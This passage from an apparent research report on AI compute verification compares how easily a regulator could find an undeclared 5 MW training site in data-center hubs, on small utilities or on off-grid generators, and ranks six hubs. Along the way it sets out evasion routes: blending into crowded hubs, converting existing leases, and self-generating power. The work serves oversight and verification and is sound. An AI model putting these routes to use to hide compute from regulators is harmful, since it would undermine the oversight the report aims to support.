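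Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network, because a training run may continue after losing one site. A verifier would therefore have to decide whether to visit the first site immediately or wait until it had identified others. Leads also point to lawful businesses that use the same landlords and suppliers. In the invented hub, a shared supplier would be a reason to move a site up the list, but the inspectors would still have to look inside.

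## Comparing a crowded hub with an isolated site

An operator could also put the reference site far from any hub, either as a large customer of a small rural utility or off the grid with its own generators. The site would have no similar buildings to blend in with, but it would escape the notice of most people who track data centers in a hub.

### Cover and scrutiny

A hub may hide the site because its lawful neighbors look much the same. WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026) reports over 250 data centers in Loudoun County alone, which is only part of the Northern Virginia hub. They all have steady loads, cooling equipment and generators, and trucks bring them new servers all year. This weakens almost every kind of evidence. A search of meter data flags many lawful sites, an image shows the same chillers next door, and a tip about a building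 full of servers could describe most of the buildings nearby.

A hub may expose the site because power there is scarce. *More data centers equal more electricity demand* (Virginia Business, 2026) reports that Dominion had requests for about 70,000 MW of future data centers in February 2026, roughly three times its current load. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes how utilities are using special rates and other measures to weed out speculative projects. Brokers in a hub track leases of a few megawatts, and residents and reporters attend planning hearings on new buildings, while a remote county may have nobody who counts data centers.

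Despite all this attention, there is no agreed list of Virginia's data centers. Virginia Business cites a Pew Research count of nearly 650, while JoJack's count is 451. The two may define a data center differently, but the gap of about 200 suggests that a small one could easily be missing from either.

### How much space a newcomer could lease

Unleased capacity gives a rough test of the scarcity argument. CBRE publishes the available megawatts for the American hubs. For the other three hubs, the table's figures are CBRE's inventory multiplied by its vacancy rate, the share of inventory built but not leased. For example, Singapore has 821 MW of inventory and a 2.0% vacancy rate, so about 16 MW is unleased.

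| Hub | Date | Unleased capacity (MW) | Reference site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Mid-2026 | 10.8 | 46% |
| Phoenix | Mid-2026 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Singapore | First quarter of 2026 | About 16 | 30% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | Mid-2026 | 39.6 | 13% |
| Amsterdam | First quarter of 2026 | About 60 | 8% |
| Frankfurt | First quarter of 2026 | About 61 | 8% |

The 5 MW site equals 0.11% of Northern Virginia's data-center inventory but 46% of the 10.8 MW still unleased. Leasing that much would lower the vacancy rate from 0.24% to 0.13%, and brokers would probably know about the deal. The operator might not find a suitable hall, because the 10.8 MW could be scattered over several buildings. CBRE reports that tenants have trouble securing 5 to 10 MW in one block, and that customers have already committed to all the capacity due to open in 2026.

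A new tenant would also have to satisfy a landlord who can choose between customers. Asking rents in Northern Virginia have reached $160 to $185 per kilowatt per month for tenants that need at least 10 MW. The landlord would want to know who was paying, since 5 MW would cost about $10 million a year at those rates.

The test looks weaker if the site is compared with the space leased over time, because a 5 MW lease would stand out among the remaining vacancies but not among the year's deals. Tenants in Northern Virginia took up 467.7 MW more than they gave up in the first half of 2026. The reference site would be about 1% of that, or two days of net leasing. Little of this space ever appears as vacant because most tenants sign before a building is finished.

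The shares also change quickly. Based on CBRE's first-quarter vacancy rate, Dallas had about 22 MW available, and the site would have taken 22% of it. By mid-year, available capacity had grown to 39.6 MW and the site's share had fallen to 13%.

The strongest objection to the scarcity argument is that it applies only to newcomers. A company that has leased 5 MW for years could replace its web servers with AI servers without signing a lease or asking the utility for power, so it would not appear in any count of new deals. The switch might still leave evidence, because a hall designed for ordinary servers may need new cooling for racks that draw over 100 kW each. According to w.media's *FLAP-D markets plagued by grid constraints and moratoriums* (2026), some AI cloud companies in London are retrofitting older buildings for dense computing. A verifier could ask landlords and cooling contractors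 about such work.

Among the people who watch data centers, Virginia residents worry about power use, water and noise, and brokers care whether a tenant can pay. Neither group needs to know whether the computers are training a model. Cloud companies know more, since they own the computers and rent them out. Heim and Pilz point out in Transformer that these companies collect data on their clients' utilization and network traffic. A colocation landlord usually knows only the tenant's name and power use.

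### Power queues, moratoria and opposition

Northern Virginia has tightened its rules most visibly. Loudoun County ended administrative approval of new data centers on March 18, 2025, according to Schneider and Stolley (2025), two lawyers at Holland & Knight. Developers now need a special exception, with public hearings before the planning commission and the county's elected supervisors. Prince William County's supervisors voted unanimously to end automatic approvals in September 2026, as Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

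Opposition has stopped individual projects too. In October 2026, Amazon dropped its plan for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn after residents and elected officials fought it (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

Loudoun's supervisors then voted for a 12-month pause on data centers and electrical substations, Cornfield (2026) reported on November 18 in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. The county will not accept new applications, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026). The pause may face a legal challenge. When the supervisors voted 6–1 in July to study the idea, the county attorney told them that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's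 *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). State lawmakers have prepared their own moratorium bills for the session that starts in January, The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) reports.

Central Frankfurt's grid is short of capacity, and upgrades are unlikely before the 2030s, according to w.media's July 2026 summary of CBRE's findings. Some towns are also rezoning land to restrict data centers. Central Amsterdam has power shortages and a moratorium on new projects above 70 MW, although a few developers have won approval by reusing earlier permits. Singapore still rations new capacity through the rounds it began in 2022, and CBRE reports that large blocks of space there are getting harder to secure.

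By the end of 2025, large customers in Texas had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 200 GW of demand, a statewide total that includes many speculative projects. Phoenix began requiring special permits for data centers in July 2025, and the city council of nearby Chandler unanimously rejected a proposed data center that December.

Several of these restrictions would not apply to a 5 MW site. Amsterdam's threshold is 14 times the site's IT capacity. S&P Global reported in August 2026 that Montgomery County, Maryland, had paused permits for 18 months, but only for data centers that demand at least 25 MW. Loudoun's pause covers new applications, so it does not affect a tenant moving into an existing hall.

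The pause could still help a verifier. If nobody can apply to build a data center, any new building with chillers and generators should match an application from before the pause. The benefit would come slowly, because developers already had more than 2,400 MW under construction in the hub in mid-2026.

### Six megawatts on a small utility

A small utility would easily notice the reference site. Suppose the utility's peak load is 50 MW and its average load is 25 MW. The site's steady 6 MW would equal 12% of the peak and raise annual electricity sales by 24%. The utility would probably have to buy more power and might need a larger transformer.

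The step test that failed for hub totals works easily here. With a forecast error of 1%, or 0.5 MW, one hourly reading on each side of the step is enough. Small systems are usually less predictable, but even with a 5% error, four independent readings are enough. If the errors are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, the analyst needs about 60 hours of readings on each side.

| | Utility with a 50 MW peak | Dominion's data-center customers |
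|---|---|---|
| Site's 6 MW as a share of peak load | 12% | 0.15% |
| Hourly readings needed on each side, with a 1% error | 1 | 800 |
| Time for ordinary growth to add 6 MW | 12 years, at an assumed 1% a year | 3.6 days |

Growth in electricity demand makes the largest difference. An analyst in Northern Virginia has to pick out one increase among many similar ones, while a rural utility may not have connected a customer this large in a decade.

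New York's municipal utilities faced this situation in 2018, when cryptocurrency miners came looking for cheap hydropower. The New York Municipal Power Agency (2018), which buys power for 36 of them, told regulators that a customer had asked for 5 MW from a utility whose highest load ever was 11 MW. It called the request "overwhelming physically as well as financially". The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018) cites the agency's estimate that a prospective 5 MW customer in the village of Akron would have raised the average household's bill by about 30%.

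The commission approved special rates for customers that demand more than 300 kW and use over 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. Applicants must also describe the equipment they want to power. The density threshold is useful for identifying a data center. Apart from customers with a special power allocation for economic development, the densest existing customer was a packaging company that used about 150 kilowatt-hours per square foot. In a building of 1,000 square meters, the reference site would use about 4,900 kilowatt-hours per square foot, nearly 20 times the threshold. The threshold would be much less useful in a hub because the neighboring data centers would exceed it too.

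### Rural mines that people noticed

Several documented cases of loads close to 6 MW in small communities are cryptocurrency mines. The grid-connected mines in this table were paying customers or applicants, unlike the mines that utilities caught stealing power.

| Place | Size | Power supply | How it came to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plattsburgh, New York, 2018 | Over 11 MW for two customers | City utility | Higher electricity bills |
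| Akron, New York, 2018 | 5 MW requested | Village utility | The customer's application |
| Hadsel, Norway, closed 2024 | About 9 MW on average | Local grid | Mine already known; neighbors complained of noise |
| Sturgeon County, Alberta, 2020 | 5 MW | Own gas generators | Neighbors' noise complaints |
| Kirkwall, Alberta, 2020 | 3.5 MW | Own gas generators | The investigation of the Sturgeon site |
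| Westlock County, Alberta, 2021 | 8.9 MW | Own gas generators | Regulators were already investigating the company |

In Plattsburgh, two customers added more than 11 MW to a system of 122 MW. The city used up its allowance of cheap hydropower and had to buy the rest at higher prices. According to the New York commission's order, this cost over $200,000 in January 2018 and raised the average household's bill by more than 6%. Some residents faced much larger increases in February. One told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that his bill had gone from about $70 to $170.

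Seven Days also described Coinmint's mine in an old strip mall. The signs on its doors did not name the company, but its fans were loud enough to hear outside, and many residents knew what was there. In March, the city stopped considering new mines for 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bitcoin mining banned by New York town upset over soaring electricity bills* (2018).

The city is still concerned about such loads. City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-1 of 2026* (2026), proposed in May, would require a permit for any use of 1 MW or more. It explicitly covers AI computing and would let the city add together the loads of related sites. City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-2 of 2026* (2026), proposed in August, would temporarily ban some energy-intensive computing facilities. The reference site would be well above the 1 MW threshold, but most grid rules in the American hubs would not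 cover it.

The Norwegian mine used about 80 gigawatt-hours a year and provided around 20% of the local grid company's revenue, according to ForkLog. The Block's *Residents of a Norwegian town complained about a Bitcoin mine's noise* (2024) reports that residents had complained for years before the mine closed in September 2024. The grid company then had to raise other customers' bills to replace the lost revenue. A small utility may therefore notice a large customer immediately and have a strong financial reason to keep it.

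These cases probably make isolated sites look easier to find than they are. Mines that nobody noticed do not make the news, and most of these operators were not trying to hide. Mining machines also tend to be noisy, while an AI site with better soundproofing might not bother its neighbors. All of these mines belonged to private companies in countries with a free press. A state hiding its own site could tell the local utility what to record and discourage residents from talking.

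A site that its own utility notices may still be hard for a national verifier to find. The United States has about 2,000 municipal utilities and nearly 900 electric cooperatives, and the verifier would not know which to ask. Suppose it wrote to 1,000 small utilities and each had three lawful customers with steady loads above 3 MW. If there were one undeclared site among them, the base rate would be 1 in 3,001, much lower than the 1 in 201 in the Virginia example.

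Asking only about new customers would shorten the list a great deal. If one utility in twenty had connected a lawful load of that size in the past year, the list would have 50 lawful sites and the undeclared one. This would help less in Northern Virginia, where large new loads are common. It would also miss a rural site that had taken over an old factory's account and drew about the same power.

### A site with its own generators

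A site that generates all its own power has no electricity account for the verifier to find. The Alberta cases show how well this can hide a small load, even when the operator takes few precautions. Link Global ran bitcoin mines beside gas wells and powered them by burning the gas in off-grid generators. The Alberta Utilities Commission found in *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2021) that the company had started two of these power plants without approval.

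The 5 MW plant in Sturgeon County began running on August 27, 2020, near a residential community. Neighbors complained about the noise, which a survey later measured at up to 1.7 decibels above the nighttime limit. Their complaints led to an investigation, and the commission's enforcement staff brought a case in March 2021. By then, the plant had been running for more than six months, long enough for two 90-day training runs.

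The 3.5 MW plant near Kirkwall had opened two months earlier. Its nearest neighbor was about 2 km away, and nobody complained. The plant entered the case only when the company and the enforcement staff negotiated a settlement.

Link Global started a third plant on March 10, 2021, two days before the staff filed their case about the first. Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022), which uses the company's later name, describes six generators in Westlock County totaling 8.9 MW. The plant ran until the end of November, while regulators were dealing with its owner. The staff also accused the company of concealing its actions, but left that for the penalty stage. According to Rocky Mountain Outlook, the case ended after nearly three years with a fine of about C$400,000, including legal costs, and a ban on operating in the province.

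Alberta once allowed some power plants below 10 MW to open without an application if the owner used all the power and the plant met noise and environmental conditions. *Off-Grid Energy for Bitcoin Mines in Alberta* (Bankes, 2021) criticized this exemption because it let operators decide for themselves whether they qualified. The commission abolished it in March 2022. Operators must now apply, which gives a verifier a list of lawful plants to compare with images. A plant whose operator ignores the rule would still be missing from the list.

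Generating power on site creates other evidence, because the site needs a steady supply of fuel. If gas generators turned 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, the reference site would burn about 39,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day. A pipeline company or well owner would have to supply it, and at the Alberta sites other companies owned the gas facilities. Diesel generators that are 40% efficient would need about 36,000 liters a day, roughly one tanker truckload. A verifier could ask fuel suppliers about customers with a large, constant demand and no obvious reason for it.

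At 35% efficiency, the generators would also release 11 MW of heat, on top of the 6 MW from the computers. Their exhaust stacks and radiators would be much hotter, so a 3.5-meter thermal image should show them more clearly than it would show a chiller. But the analyst would have to know where to look, and oil and gas fields have many legitimate engines that also run day and night.

Emissions permits are another possible record. Alberta requires environmental approval for most thermal power plants above 1 MW, and Link Global had none for these plants. Generator permits in a hub mostly cover emergency equipment, so a permit for generators that run all year would stand out there, though it might look routine in a gas field.

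### The two locations compared

The table assumes a domestic regulator that can obtain records from utilities and landlords.

| Question | Tenant in a hub | Own building in a hub | Isolated, on a small utility | Isolated, with its own generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a load there? | Yes, from the landlord's submeter | Yes, from the customer account | Yes, and the utility has probably noticed it | Uncertain without a complaint, fuel record or image |
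| Is it a data center? | Yes, because the building is a known data center | Probably, from registers and images | Probably, from its energy density or application | Uncertain without a visit, because other gas-powered sites look similar |
| Is it training AI? | Not without inspection or a witness | Not without inspection or a witness | Not without inspection or a witness | Not without inspection or a witness |

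A regulator with these powers can see the electricity used in a hub, but the site is hard to distinguish from lawful data centers, especially if it is a tenant. An isolated location on a small utility's grid is probably easier to search, because there are fewer data centers the site could be mistaken for. If an isolated site has no grid connection, the regulator may never learn that the load exists, and isolation could hide the site better than a hub.

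An outsider with only satellite images would have difficulty finding the site in either location. The building would be about the same size in both, near the limit of what analysts can recognize. The outsider would have too many similar buildings to choose from in a hub and far more land to search in the countryside.

Local scrutiny occasionally reveals what the computers are for. In June 2026, the owner of a bitcoin mine in North Tonawanda, New York, asked the city's planners to approve a redesign. The mine's plant manager said the new equipment would be for AI instead of mining, according to The Energy Mag's *North Tonawanda Extends Data Center Pause as AI Conversion Plan Faces Pushback* (2026). The city learned this because the company applied for approval and answered truthfully, and the operator of an undeclared site might do neither.

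### Ranking the six hubs

This ranking starts with the hub where a domestic regulator would probably have the best chance of finding the reference site and ends with the one where it would have the worst. It is a judgment based on the available records, since nobody has measured detection rates in any of the hubs. It considers both a site in its own building and one that is a tenant in someone else's.

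1. **Singapore.** One national government allocates new capacity, licenses electrical installations and can question landlords throughout the hub. It has only 70 or so data centers to check, and little unleased space for a newcomer.
2. **Amsterdam.** The hub is small and grows slowly, and both EU and Dutch reporting rules cover a 5 MW site. It has about 60 MW of unleased space, however, and many European operators have failed to report.
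3. **Frankfurt.** German law gives the regulator a register and requires landlords to calculate each customer's energy use. But the hub is larger than Amsterdam's, grows twice as fast and spreads over several towns and network operators.
4. **Northern Virginia.** Dominion's short list of data-center customers, public generator permits and very low vacancy would all help. The hub also has the most lawful neighbors and the largest annual growth in megawatts, and it lacks a register of small sites that a regulator could use for enforcement.
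5. **Phoenix.** Unleased space is almost as scarce as in Northern Virginia, and the county issues generator permits. Arizona appears to have no general register, though, and the regulator would need records from two utilities under different authorities.
6. **Dallas.** The hub has more unleased space than Phoenix or Northern Virginia and the fastest percentage growth of the six. The main Texas rules start at 75 MW, and many emergency generators need no individual registration.

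Hubs ranked next to each other could easily swap places. If the site were known to be a tenant, Frankfurt might move to first place because German landlords should already have the required figure for its energy use. Frankfurt would lose that advantage if Germany repealed the requirement. Northern Virginia could fall below Phoenix for such a site, because the regulator would have to check the tenants of many more large buildings there.

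A foreign inspectorate without access to private records would need a different ranking. Singapore could lose first place because its main advantages depend on government files. Northern Virginia would probably move up, since its generator permits, planning hearings and local news coverage are public.
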